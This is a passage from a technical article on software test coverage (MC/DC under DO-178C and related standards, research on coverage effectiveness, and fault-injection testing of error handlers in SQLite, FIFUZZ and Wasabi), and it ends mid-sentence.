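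The safety engineers also have to review any requirement that the team adds at this stage. The new timeout, for example, might shut down equipment that another system relies on. If the team wrote a requirement that merely described the existing code in order to justify a test, it would repeat the mistake of testing from the code.

Dead code and deactivated code can look identical in a coverage report. Dead code is in the program by mistake and cannot run in any operational configuration. The team has to remove it because no requirement describes what it would do if a later change made it reachable. Deactivated code is included on purpose. Some of it runs only in other configurations, and some, such as a factory diagnostic routine, should never run in flight. For a diagnostic routine, the team must show that the mechanism that disables it works even when inputs are abnormal.

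DO-178C does not class defensive code as dead, although there may be no legitimate input that reaches it. Testers can often reach it by calling a function in isolation with an invalid value. Where that is impossible, the team has to document why, and an assessor should check that the explanation covers hardware faults and corrupted memory as well as correct inputs.

Deleting defensive code would raise the coverage figure but could make the aircraft less safe. EASA recommends that designers identify foreseeable errors, such as division by zero, and specify how the software should handle each one. For levels A and B, it also recommends considering run-time protection, because static analysis or arguments about probability may not be enough on their own. Following this advice adds rarely executed branches, and so adds to the work of covering them.

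### A handler that only a hardware fault can trigger

Suppose that a level A flight control computer sends commands to a control surface through an output circuit and reads back what the circuit actually sent. If the two values differ, the circuit has failed and the software must shut that channel down. During its self-test on the ground, the software creates a mismatch on purpose, so it must ignore the difference then:

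```
if readback_differs and not self_test:
    shut_down_channel()
```

MC/DC requires three tests of this decision. Working hardware produces two of the cases: normal flight, where the values agree, and the self-test, where they differ but the software ignores the difference. It does not produce the third, a mismatch in flight, which is the only case that runs the handler.

The assessor first checks whether a requirement describes this case. The requirement might state that the software must shut the channel down within 20 milliseconds of a mismatch, record the fault and leave the second channel in control. Both regulators recommend specifying such handlers in the requirements, and the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) also recommends verifying them. If there is no requirement, the team has to write one and have the safety engineers review it before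 testing.

The team then has to produce the fault without breaking an output circuit for each test. Williams, who works for the test-tool company QA Systems, notes that teams often use fault injection to reach 100% structural coverage for this reason. There are several ways to do it here:

| Method | What the test runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the output circuit with a simulator that returns a wrong value | The complete, unmodified flight program | The simulator may not behave like a failed circuit |
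| Change the value in memory with a debugger | The unmodified program, but not its response to the circuit itself | Pausing the program can disturb its timing |
| Replace the function that reads the circuit with a test version | The handler, in a modified program | The team has to show that the modification does not affect the result |

The simulator gives the strongest evidence because it exercises everything from the electrical signal to the shutdown. An assessor could reasonably accept a test that uses the replaced function for MC/DC credit if other tests cover the real function. But that test would provide little evidence about the 20-millisecond limit, which needs to be tested on the real processor or an equivalent.

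The evidence should therefore include the reviewed requirement, the test procedure with expected results, an explanation of how the injected fault represents a real one, and the recorded outcome. The coverage log should show that the mismatch in flight occurred during that test. A test that only called `shut_down_channel()` directly would execute every statement in the handler without showing that a mismatch triggers it.

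If no practical test can produce the fault, the team can offer analysis instead. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows mathematical proof to replace some tests. In either case, the team has to show what the handler will do, not only that they were unable to reach it.

### Qualifying the coverage tool

All of this relies on the coverage report being correct. If a team uses a tool to automate part of the work and doesn't otherwise check the output, it has to qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable for that purpose. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. According to a table published by the FAA, a development tool for level A software needs TQL-1, because its output becomes part of the software, so a fault in the tool could introduce a fault in the aircraft. A coverage tool can only fail to reveal a problem, so it normally needs TQL-5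 at every software level. If the team also uses a verification tool's results to justify omitting other work, the tool needs TQL-4 for levels A and B.

An FAA study gives reason to take even the lowest level seriously. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) identified 31 commercial tools that measured structural coverage. They wrote a test suite to check whether such tools followed DO-178B, and a prototype of the suite revealed anomalies in all three tools they ran it on.

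The difficulty arose partly because the definitions left room for interpretation. Santhanam and colleagues identified ten issues that tool makers had to settle, including how to treat exception handling, Boolean constants, short-circuit operators and conditions that appear more than once. Two tools could give different figures for the same tests even if neither had an ordinary bug. The study is old, and three tools are too few to estimate how common the anomalies were. But GCC and Clang still omit some decisions from their figures, so a team should know what its tool counts.

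Running the coverage tool on a small program with known coverage is a useful check. For example, a tool that reports 100% MC/DC for the tests TFT, FTF and FFT of the backup function is wrong. This check doesn't replace qualification, which has to apply to the tool version, compiler and settings that the project uses.

### Source code and object code

Coverage tools usually measure the source code, but the aircraft runs object code, the machine instructions that the compiler produces from it. One source statement can become several instructions, including branches that the programmer never wrote, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. Hayhurst and colleagues cite the testing author Boris Beizer's estimate that, in a program with a lot of logic, tests that cover every source statement might cover 75% or less of the object code.

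Level A software needs additional checks on object code that the team can't trace to source statements. DO-178B already contained this rule but omitted it from the tables of objectives. *Object Code Verification and Objective A7 9*, a paper from the tool vendor LDRA, reports that some companies had resisted the rule and that DO-178C gave it a numbered objective. The checks apply only to the untraceable code and are meant to establish that those instructions are correct. Contrary to a common misconception, they don't require the team to achieve MC/DC on all the object code.

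A team may instead measure coverage on the object code if it can show that the result is equivalent to the same measure on the source. This is harder than it appears because full branch coverage of the object code does not guarantee MC/DC, even when short-circuit evaluation gives each condition its own branch. The same three tests of the backup function illustrate this.

### Rules outside civil aviation

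NASA's rule for its own projects, *SWE-219*, applies MC/DC more widely. It requires 100% MC/DC for every component a project identifies as safety-critical, however small the project is. Managers can waive a shortfall if they record the reasons and the responsible technical authorities approve. According to the accompanying handbook, an off-the-shelf operating system such as VxWorks often can't reach 100%, and projects may rely partly on the vendor's certification and testing if they test the critical functions thoroughly.

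The handbook also lists the levels at which other standards call for MC/DC. For ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, it gives ASIL D, the most demanding level. For IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, it gives SIL 1 to 3 but omits SIL 4, the highest level, where the standard recommends MC/DC most strongly. It also gives levels A and B for DO-178B, although the objective applies only to level A, so the list is worth checking against the standards. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 grade their recommendations by strength, and a team can argue for a different technique.

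### Measuring the Linux kernel

Several industries would like to use Linux in safety-critical products, but its developers did not write it for certification. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) described an effort to measure the kernel's MC/DC. The main obstacles were that compilers had only recently added support for measuring it and that the kernel had no suitable way to save the coverage data.

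In October 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, posted patches for this purpose as a request for comments. Zhang (2025), in *llvm-cov*, wrote the part that adds Clang's MC/DC measurement and included a result from the kernel's code for Intel-type processors:

```
if (msr[bit].test && !msr[bit].test(bit, data))
    continue;
```

The first condition is true when a table entry has a test function, and the second is true when that function returned false. The program reached this line 12 times and took the branch five times. But every entry had a test function, so the first condition was never false and the tool reported 50% MC/DC. Reaching 100% would require an entry without a test function. Under DO-178C, the team would also need a requirement that permits such an entry and states what the program should do with it.

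In Zhang's experiments, the limit on the number of conditions in a decision could not exceed 46, far below Clang's own maximum, because a higher limit made the kernel image too large. This excluded the longest decisions, which have 47 conditions. The patch's default limit is six, so anyone who quotes a coverage figure for the kernel should also state the limit used.

Measuring coverage would solve only part of the certification problem. A coverage study presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference used suites that kernel developers already run, such as KUnit and the Linux Test Project. Even 100% MC/DC from these suites would not satisfy DO-178C unless somebody also traced the tests to requirements, and for most of the kernel they would have to write those requirements first. Smaller components may be easier to start with. LLVM's *Add developer guide for source-level code coverage*, a documentation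 change from August 2026, explains how to produce MC/DC reports for LLVM's own C library.

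## What a complete coverage score leaves undetected

A team can reach 100% MC/DC with carefully reviewed tests and still miss a serious fault. The backup function from the earlier examples contains one, in the line that calculates the gain:

```
gain = limit / (speed - stall)
```

Suppose that all four MC/DC tests set the speed to 120 and the stall speed to 60. The program divides by the difference, 60, each time, every test passes, and the coverage tool reports 100%. But if the aircraft slows to its stall speed, the program divides by zero. Depending on the language and the type of number, it then crashes or continues with a meaningless gain.

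A robustness test with both speeds at 60 would have caught this. Symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of specific values, could have found the input automatically. Speeds close to the limit are also worth testing, because the gain at 61 is 60 times the gain at 120, and at 59 it is negative.

The score does not show whether anybody wrote this test. The line contains no decision, so a single run covers it, and the figure is 100% with or without the robustness test. The score would have been more useful if the programmer had foreseen the problem:

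```
if speed > stall:
    gain = limit / (speed - stall)
else:
    gain = max_gain
```

The original four tests never take the "else" branch, so the program that handles the rare case scores below 100%, lower than the program that omits it. The score stays there until somebody adds a test at or below stall speed.

### Kinds of fault that full coverage can miss

The division fault is partly a missing branch, which a coverage tool can't mark as unexecuted. If the requirements also omit the case, tests written from them will probably miss it.

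Other faults depend on particular data values. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. One threshold in the code was 1.7453 radians per second when it should have been 0.0017453. If a decision compares a rotation rate with that threshold, tests at 0 and 2 radians per second produce both outcomes and pass, even though the threshold is a thousand times too high. Tests written from the specification exposed the mistake.

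Those tests also found a timing fault. The satellite's software has ten modes and must stay in each for a set time before moving to the next. In mode 3, it skipped the delay when one particular parameter triggered the change, but not when a different parameter did. A tester who checked only which mode came next would have missed this at any level of coverage. Tests with complete coverage can also miss faults that depend on the order and pattern of events. For example, the HDFS handler that trusted a broken client caused serious harm only after a long series of false reports.

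A program can also have full coverage and still produce a wrong result that no test checks. If the testers of the backup function checked only whether the backup engaged, the gain could be wrong in all four tests. The coverage score would still be complete, because the tool records only that the code ran.

### The FFmpeg flaw

FFmpeg is a software library that many services use to encode and decode video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of FFmpeg code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

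Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Each frame of H.264 video consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table recording which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The table's 16-bit entries can hold numbers only up to 65,535, but the slice counter can go higher. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mark every block as unassigned. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is also numbered 65,535, and the program mistakes an unassigned entry for a neighbouring block in the same slice. It then writes outside the memory set aside for the data and crashes.

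Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, so they never trigger the fault. But they contain neighbouring blocks from the same slice and from different slices, so they make the comparison both true and false. A test suite of ordinary videos could therefore achieve full MC/DC on this decision. More runs would have exposed the fault only if they included an extremely unusual frame.

Much of the earlier testing was fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Anthropic instead had the model read the code for possible faults and run the program to confirm them. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a security flaw in a 2010 rewrite. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. Anthropic gave the five million figure when it announced the model, but the flaw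 was real and FFmpeg has patched it.

### Raising the score by splitting decisions

As the earlier example showed, a weaker set of tests achieves MC/DC on the backup function if the programmer stores part of its decision in a temporary variable:

```
fault  = primary_failed or sensors_disagree
engage = fault and airborne
```

*Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Whalen, Gay and colleagues, 2013) uses logic of this form to show the problem. Its tests give the results below when applied to the backup function. The last two columns show what happens if the programmer writes *and* instead of *or* in the first line.

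| Test | Correct "fault" | Correct "engage" | "fault" with the mistake | "engage" with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| FTF | true | false | false | false |
| FFT | false | false | false | false |
| TTT | true | true | true | true |

The four tests achieve MC/DC on both lines. Two of them produce a wrong value of "fault", but the aircraft is on the ground in both, so the backup stays off either way. Unless somebody checks the temporary variable, all four tests pass.

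On the single-line version, these tests would not satisfy MC/DC. The testers would have to add at least FTT, in which the sensors disagree in flight while the primary still works, and that test exposes the mistake. A team can therefore raise its score by splitting a decision, without adding a test or changing what the program does. Whalen and colleagues report that, in earlier work, folding temporary variables back into larger decisions improved the fault detection of MC/DC tests by up to 89%.

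Programmers often split decisions just to make them readable, so split code doesn't prove that a team tried to get around the requirement. In the HETE-2 software, only 11% of the decisions combined several conditions, which made MC/DC little harder to achieve than decision coverage. But Dupuy and Leveson found that the programmers had replaced longer decisions with nested "if" statements, which are harder to read and more prone to mistakes. Confusion in this kind of code led to the missing delay in mode 3.

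### Observable MC/DC

In the split version, each condition affects its own decision, but the effect doesn't always reach an output that the test checks. Whalen and colleagues therefore propose observable MC/DC, which requires each condition to affect the output of the whole program, not just its own decision.

Let P(t) be the program's output in test t, and let P[c = true](t) be the output when somebody forces condition c to be true at one place in the code and leaves everything else alone. For every condition c, the test suite must then contain

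- a test t for which P(t) ≠ P[c = true](t), and
- a test t for which P(t) ≠ P[c = false](t).

In test TFF, forcing "primary failed" to false changes the temporary variable but leaves the backup off, so the test does not count toward coverage of that condition. In TFT, the same change switches the backup off, so the test counts. The original four tests of the backup function (TFT, FFT, FTT and TFF) satisfy observable MC/DC on both versions of the code.

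Observable MC/DC also covers delayed effects. Control software usually runs in a loop, and a wrong value may stay in memory for several cycles before it influences an output. The effect goes unseen if the test ends too soon, so the criterion requires the test to run until the effect can reach an output.

Checking the definition literally would mean running a modified copy of the program for each value of every condition. Whalen and colleagues instead attach a tag to each condition's value, follow the tags through the calculation and count those that reach an output. This takes less computation but sometimes counts conditions that have no effect on the output. If a program sets an output to zero on both sides of an "if", the condition cannot affect that output, but its tag still reaches it.

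They tried the method on four avionics subsystems and the control logic of a microwave oven, written with many small decisions. When the tests checked only the outputs, suites that met observable MC/DC found between 2% and 88% more faults than suites that met ordinary MC/DC. When the tests also checked every internal variable, the advantage shrank to between 1% and 14%. The advantage should shrink in this way if hidden effects were the main problem, because checking every variable exposes most of them. Observable MC/DC would still not reveal the division fault, because speed and stall do not appear in any condition.

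### What the extra tests found on HETE-2

Some aviation companies have complained that MC/DC is expensive and finds few faults, but they rarely publish data. The HETE-2 study is useful because it tested real aerospace software, about 6,000 lines of C, and described what each stage found. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the software against its specification, using a simulator that supplied the sun's direction, the magnetic field and other conditions. They then measured MC/DC coverage and wrote more tests for the code that the first round had missed.

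Most of that code handled errors. The first round had not simulated a failed magnetometer, a communication error between the sensors and the computer, an impossible mode number or an absurd voltage reading. Most of the new tests showed that the software behaved correctly, but measuring coverage and writing the extra tests also exposed several faults:

- When a test selected an incorrect magnetometer value, the program used a pointer that it had never set, and crashed.
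- When one sun sensor had a communication error, the software discarded the data from all of them. This was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a sensor that had failed permanently.
- The code that checked whether the solar paddles were open still compared a variable with 1, although the programmers had since changed the value for "all four open" to 15. The controller therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia. The difference was too small for anybody to notice in the first round.

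The study gives good evidence for looking at unexecuted code, but weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular. Decision coverage could also have exposed the paddle fault, as the paper acknowledges, and any test that ran the faulty magnetometer code would probably have exposed the bad pointer. One problem was found only because MC/DC required a test of the second condition in a decision, but it would have caused no damage.

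Coverage measurement and the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study did not compare this with spending the same time on more tests based on the specification, so its results don't separate the benefit of a coverage target from the benefit of having more tests.

### Coverage and the number of tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate those two effects. They randomly drew tests from the developers' suites for five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, to make 31,000 smaller suites. Each contained a fixed number of tests, from 3 to 3,000. They measured how many mutants each suite detected. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault, such as a reversed condition.

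Suites with higher coverage usually detected more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when ranking the suites by coverage and by mutants detected gives the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, τ was between 0.80 and 0.85 across all suites but fell to about zero among suites of the same size. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter measures of coverage were hardly better at predicting how many mutants a suite detected. They concluded that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may add expense without necessarily adding quality.

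The evidence does not support that conclusion very well. The study's strictest measure, which required every combination of conditions, was similar to MC/DC but not the same, and the developers' full suites reached only 9% to 70% on it. Some earlier studies had found that coverage begins to matter only at very high levels, which these suites rarely reached. The researchers also discarded every mutant that the developers' full suite failed to detect, up to 35% of the total in one program, because some mutants behave exactly like the original and checking each one by hand would have taken too long. This removed any fault in code that no test had run, so the study provides little evidence about untested error handlers.

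At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared test suites, about 200 of them written by developers, from many open-source projects and found that coverage predicted how many mutants a suite would detect. Statement coverage was the best predictor, ahead of block, branch and path coverage. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction, although Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that this is hard to interpret because size and coverage are so closely related.

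The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. A coverage figure can help distinguish a well-tested project from a neglected one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two test suites of the same size for the same program.

### Tests generated to reach full coverage

Software can now automatically write tests that achieve MC/DC, which is tempting when a standard requires it. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) examined how well such tests find faults in four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking and two parts of a medical infusion pump. For each system, they created 250 mutants and used a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states, to generate tests for each coverage measure. They compared each suite with a random suite of equal size.

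On the four avionics systems, the suites generated for condition coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC did worse than random tests, finding up to 40.6% fewer faults when the tests checked only the outputs. On the other three systems, the generated suites matched or beat the random ones but generally still found fewer than half of the mutants. The infusion pump also came with a set of real faults, on which the generated tests did up to 93.4% worse than random ones.

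A likely reason, which Whalen and colleagues had already observed, is that a short test can satisfy MC/DC by running faulty code but end before the wrong value reaches an output. The results for observable MC/DC support this explanation, since test suites generated for it usually did at least as well as random suites.

Gay and colleagues also generated random tests first and then kept a subset that still reached full coverage. These suites sometimes found more faults, up to 13.1% more, than purely random suites of the same size. Coverage was therefore more useful for choosing among existing tests than for generating new ones. None of these comparisons included tests that people had written from requirements, the kind DO-178C calls for.

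### Coverage as a check on requirements-based tests

Supporters of MC/DC reply that many of these criticisms concern a use it was never intended for. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes MC/DC as a measure of whether the requirements-based tests are adequate, especially for logical expressions. The paper addressed a sceptical industry. In a 1999 survey it cites, more than 75% of respondents found the requirement difficult to meet, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

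According to the official clarification of DO-178B that they quote, requirements-based tests, not structural coverage, are meant to show that the software does what it should. On this view, MC/DC was not meant to catch the division fault, which is a failure of the requirements or the robustness tests.

Gay and colleagues agree that coverage should supplement other testing, but they expect some testers to generate tests to satisfy any coverage measure a standard requires. DO-178C does not allow expected results to be copied from the code, so a team that follows it can't reach 100% just by generating tests. But the coverage score is the same whether or not the team followed this rule.

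The supporters' reply also relies heavily on the robustness tests, which have no comparable score. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that nobody had defined an objective measure of software quality, and that this was one reason for relying on structural coverage. An assessor therefore receives an exact percentage for structural coverage but has to judge the choice of abnormal inputs by reading the tests.

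An assessor learns more from the score by asking for the first measurement as well as the last. By the end of a project, most level A software will show 100% or a justified gap. The list of branches that the requirements-based tests missed at first shows where the requirements or the tests were weak, as it did for the error handlers on HETE-2. A line such as the division leaves no missed branch in the report, so the assessor has to check that somebody tested each input at and beyond its limits.

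## Testing exception paths by making operations fail

A tester can trigger the division fault by choosing the right speeds, but has to cause or simulate events such as a full disk or a broken network connection to run the code that handles them. The flight control example needed fault injection for a single handler. Testers can also use it systematically, on every operation that can fail in a program.

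In *Fuzzing Error Handling Code using Context-Sensitive Software Fault Injection*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues read 824 source files from nine widely used C programs to find places where a failure would trigger an error handler. About 42% of these places depended on occasional events, such as a shortage of memory, and the rest on the program's input. Fuzzers normally vary only the input, so they rarely trigger the failures that depend on occasional events. Of 393 published security flaws that six fuzzing tools had found, 121 involved error handling, and only 11 of those depended on an occasional event.

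### Failing one call at a time

Testers first list the operations that can fail, such as requests for memory, disk writes and network calls. They then put a wrapper around these operations that counts the calls and can return an error in place of the normal result. The test is a loop:

```
n = 1
repeat:
    restore the starting state
    run the workload, making call number n fail
    switch the fault off and check the results
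    stop if the workload finished before reaching call n
    n = n + 1
```

Suppose that a word processor saves a document by writing the new version to a temporary file and then renaming that file over the old one. It makes five calls that can fail, so the loop runs six times:

| Call that fails | What should be true afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve memory for the text | The user sees an error and the old document is intact |
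| 2. Create the temporary file | The same, and the program has released the memory |
| 3. Write the text to the file | The same, and the program has closed and deleted the temporary file |
| 4. Force the text onto the disk | As for call 3, and the program has not renamed the file |
| 5. Rename the file | As for call 3 |
| None | The new version has replaced the old one |

If the programmer forgot to check the result of call 4, the program would still pass every ordinary test. But if a real disk error occurred there, the program would replace a good document with one that might be incomplete and tell the user that the save had worked. The fourth run exposes this mistake even if the simulated failure leaves the file undamaged, because the user sees no error.

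### How SQLite tests memory and disk failures

SQLite's developers use this procedure to simulate both memory and disk failures in SQLite, a database engine that other programs include as a component. SQLite lets a program substitute its own version of malloc(), the standard C function for requesting memory. The tests run an operation repeatedly with a version of malloc() that fails on the first request in the first run, on the second request in the second run, and so on, until the operation finishes without a failure.

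The developers run each loop twice. On the first pass, malloc() fails once and then works normally. On the second, it keeps failing after the first failure. A handler that needs memory, for instance to compose an error message, may work on the first pass and fail on the second.

To simulate disk errors, the tests replace the layer through which SQLite reads and writes files. A simulated error can represent a full disk, faulty hardware, a network outage or a change of permissions during an operation. The loop again runs once with a single failure and once with continuous failures. The tests then switch the errors off and run SQLite's integrity check to see whether the failure damaged the database.

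Power cuts are harder to simulate because the operating system may not have stored everything the program wrote. In one set of tests, a second process starts changing a database and crashes at a random moment during a write. The test software reorders and corrupts the writes that SQLite had not forced onto the disk. The main process then reopens the database and checks that each change either took full effect or had no effect.

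Some embedded devices can't start a second process, so another set of tests keeps the files in memory. It takes a snapshot after a chosen number of disk operations and lets the work finish. It then restores the snapshot several times, each time adding different random damage of the kind a power cut causes. Random damage only samples the states a crash could leave behind, whereas model checking can search all of them if the model is small enough.

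The developers also combine failures, for example by refusing memory while SQLite is recovering from an earlier crash.

### What to check after each failure

The tester should check at least these properties after every injected failure:

| Property | How to check it | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | The program reports the error, then continues or stops as its requirements state | The code uses a pointer that the failed call never set |
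| No leak | Compare memory, open files and locks before and after | The handler returns early without releasing them |
| No corrupted data | Run a consistency check with the fault switched off | The handler leaves an update half finished |
| Correct recovery | Repeat the operation without the fault | A leftover file or setting blocks the second attempt |

SQLite's tests look for leaks automatically on every run, including those with injected failures.

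These properties are useful because they apply wherever the failure occurs, and writing a separate expected result for each of a thousand failures would be impractical. For a database, one such property is that a change either takes full effect or leaves no trace. This is a weak check, since it doesn't establish that the user received the right error message. Important handlers therefore also need individual tests, with expected results taken from their requirements.

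In May 2023, SQLite had about 156,000 lines of code and 92 million lines of tests, a ratio few projects could match. But that total covers every kind of test, not just those that make operations fail. The loop that forces failures is short, and a project can use its existing tests as the workload.

### What the runs cost

A workload with n failure points needs n runs to test every single failure and n(n − 1)/2 runs to test every pair. With 1,000 failure points and one second per run:

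| Failures per run | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Two | 499,500 | 5.8 days |
| Three | 166,167,000 | 5.3 years |

Testing continuous failures as well doubles the number of runs in the first row to 2,000. The runs are independent, so 100 machines could test all the pairs in about 83 minutes, but triples would still take 19 days.

The figure for pairs is a rough estimate because it assumes that the program makes the same 1,000 calls even after one fails. In practice, the first failure sends the program into a handler, which makes its own calls, and the program skips many of the original ones. Failures inside the handler are often more interesting. If each handler makes 20 calls that can fail, testing a second failure at each of those calls takes 20,000 runs, or about five and a half hours.

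Some evidence suggests that injecting one failure at a time finds most error-handling bugs. Of the 46 that Jiang and colleagues found by fault injection, 42 needed only one failure. However, their tool tries single failures first and had 24 hours for each test, so it was less likely to find bugs that need two. The programs also ran on one machine, whereas in the distributed systems that Yuan and colleagues studied, most failures needed more than one event, although many of those events were ordinary requests and not faults. A sensible order is to test each failure alone, then second failures during recovery, and other pairs only if time remains.

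### Choosing which failures to inject

A long workload may contain millions of calls, so even single failures can be too many to test. Tools reduce the number by treating similar calls as one failure point, but they can miss faults if they group too many calls together. Jiang and colleagues give an example, shown here in simplified form:

```
prepare(item):
    buffer = allocate()
    if buffer is null:
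        free(item)
        exit

first_task(x):
    prepare(x)

second_task(y):
    free(y)
    prepare(y)
```

The program runs `first_task` and then `second_task`. If the allocation fails during `second_task`, the handler frees `y`, which the program has already freed. Freeing memory twice can corrupt other data. A tool that makes this allocation fail every time will never find the fault, because the program exits during `first_task`.

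Jiang and colleagues' tool, FIFUZZ, identifies a failure point by its place in the code and its calling context, the chain of function calls that led there. It can therefore make the allocation fail only when `second_task` requests it. SQLite's counter would find this fault too, since it counts the two allocations separately. But a loop that calls `prepare` a million times from the same place adds a million failure points to the counter's list and only one to FIFUZZ's. However, FIFUZZ makes every call in the chosen context fail, so it could miss a fault that appears only when the first 500 calls succeed and the next one fails.

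FIFUZZ describes each run as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each point that should fail. It starts with a normal run, in which every digit is 0, and then makes each point fail on its own. It keeps a row only if the run reaches code that no earlier run had reached, and then changes each of that row's digits in turn. It therefore tries combinations of failures only where an earlier failure led to new code. Between 2% and 3% of the rows reached new code, compared with 0.02% or less of the inputs that the tool generated in the usual way.

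The tool found 50 bugs in the nine programs, and the developers had confirmed 32 of them when the study appeared. Of the 50 bugs, 46 were in error handling, and these came from only 18 places in the code. In the parser generator Bison, four separate bugs came from one memory request that the program reached through different chains of calls. In most cases the function where the failure occurred handled it properly and returned an error, but a function further up the chain mishandled the error, so a unit test of the lower function would have passed. Testers should therefore inject failures at the lowest level but check the results at the top.

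Later tools use different methods to choose which operations should fail. According to *HuntFUZZ* (2024), iFIZZ uses the program's state at the moment of failure to avoid testing nearly identical cases, and EH-Fuzz uses "error coverage", a measure of how many failure scenarios have been tried, to guide its tests. *Testing error handling code with software fault injection*, the paper that introduced EH-Fuzz, reports 45 new bugs in nine programs and six parts of operating system kernels, including bugs that FIFUZZ missed. In the journal version of *HuntFUZZ*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tools did not account for correlations between failure points, and they group related points.

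A team can also rank operations by how often they have failed in service. This focuses testing on failures that users are likely to meet, but it favours those that have already happened. Google's failure records from before its outage would probably not have led testers to try a policy with blank fields.

All these methods work best if the program makes its calls in the same order every time. In a system with many machines, the 700th call may be a disk write in one run and a network request in the next, so testers may be unable to reproduce a failure. Deterministic simulation solves this by running the whole system with a simulated clock, network and disk. A random number generator decides which messages arrive late and which operations fail. Starting the generator from the same number, called the seed, repeats the run exactly.

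Testers can try thousands of seeds overnight and replay any that led to a property violation. The arithmetic of random testing still applies, but testers can set the failure rates far higher than in real use. The simulation will not reveal faults that depend on differences between real and simulated hardware.

### Retry code

Many handlers respond to a failure by retrying the operation. A bug in the retry code may appear only on the second attempt or the hundredth, so a test that injects one failure and ends once it reaches the handler will miss it.

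Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, examined 70 retry bugs in widely used distributed systems written in Java. Developers had marked 80% of them as "major" or worse. The bugs divide almost evenly into three groups:

| What was wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 25 | A library that HBase uses began to return a new temporary error, and for over a year HBase did not retry after it |
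| When to retry, or how many times | 23 | In HDFS, a negative limit on the number of retries made the program retry forever |
| How to retry | 22 | HBase failed while creating a set of files, and the retry failed because some of the files already existed |

The systems' own tests were unlikely to find these bugs. Nearly 10% of the unit tests ran code that could retry, but temporary errors almost never occurred during testing. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests injected one, and most of those checked little more than whether the right handler caught the exception.

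Stoica and colleagues built Wasabi, a tool that turns existing unit tests into retry tests. It first runs the whole test suite to find which tests reach which retry code, then assigns each piece of retry code to a test to avoid repeating work. In about 10% of the tests that reached retry code, developers had limited the number of retries to two or fewer, so Wasabi restores the normal settings.

It then runs each chosen test twice, much as SQLite's developers run their loops. In one run the operation fails once, so the retry can succeed and the test continues into the code that follows. This can expose leftover files or incorrect records from the first attempt. In the other run the operation fails up to 100 times, more than any retry limit that the systems set. Wasabi reports a possible bug in three situations:

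- The program is still retrying after 100 failures or 15 minutes.
- It does not pause between attempts.
- The test ends with a different exception from the one that Wasabi injected.

The last check avoids many false alarms, since a program that gives up and passes on the original exception is usually behaving correctly.

The retry code was hard to find because 45% of the bugs involved queues or state machines rather than simple loops. Variable names and comments were often better clues than the structure of the code. Stoica and colleagues therefore combined conventional code analysis with a language model, GPT-4, which they used to check whether each source file contained retry code. They also used both methods to look for bugs without running the program.

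The injected failures produced 63 reports, of which 42 were real bugs. Analysing the code without running it produced 148 reports, of which 87 were real bugs. Twenty bugs appeared in both groups, so the two methods together found 109. Injecting failures alone would have missed 67 of these, and analysing the code alone would have missed 22.

Fault injection can't show whether the program should have retried at all, because that depends on whether the real failure would have been temporary. To check this, Wasabi compares different parts of the same program. If most of the code retries after a particular exception but one place doesn't, Wasabi reports that place. Eight of its nine reports of this kind were real bugs.

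Wasabi's check for pauses is also limited because it would accept a fixed pause of one second. Thousands of machines that all waited that long could still overload a server by retrying together, which is why Google's restarting tasks needed random intervals. A unit test on a single machine would not reveal this problem, so the team also needs to review the retry policy or test it under a realistic load.

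### Impossible faults and missing faults

An injected failure causes a false alarm if it could never happen in reality. FIFUZZ tries to avoid this by treating a library function as able to fail only if programmers check its result in more than 60% of its calls. A higher threshold would exclude more functions that cannot fail, but also more that can.

FIFUZZ selected 9,795 of the roughly 778,000 function calls in the nine programs as possible failure points. After reading the functions involved, the researchers judged that only 1,822 (19%) of the selected calls could really fail. This review took one student only two hours, because the calls involved just 287 different functions. Skipping it could have produced many false alarms.

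Whether a failure is realistic can depend on where the program runs. SQLite's developers write that malloc() never fails in practice on servers and workstations but that such failures are "frighteningly common" on embedded devices. Jiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause these failures by using up the available memory. The same bug might be unimportant in a desktop program but serious in a medical device. If a team dismisses a failure as impossible, it should record the reason, because it may not hold on a new platform.

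Missing faults are more dangerous than impossible ones, because they produce no reports at all. They can be missing for several reasons:

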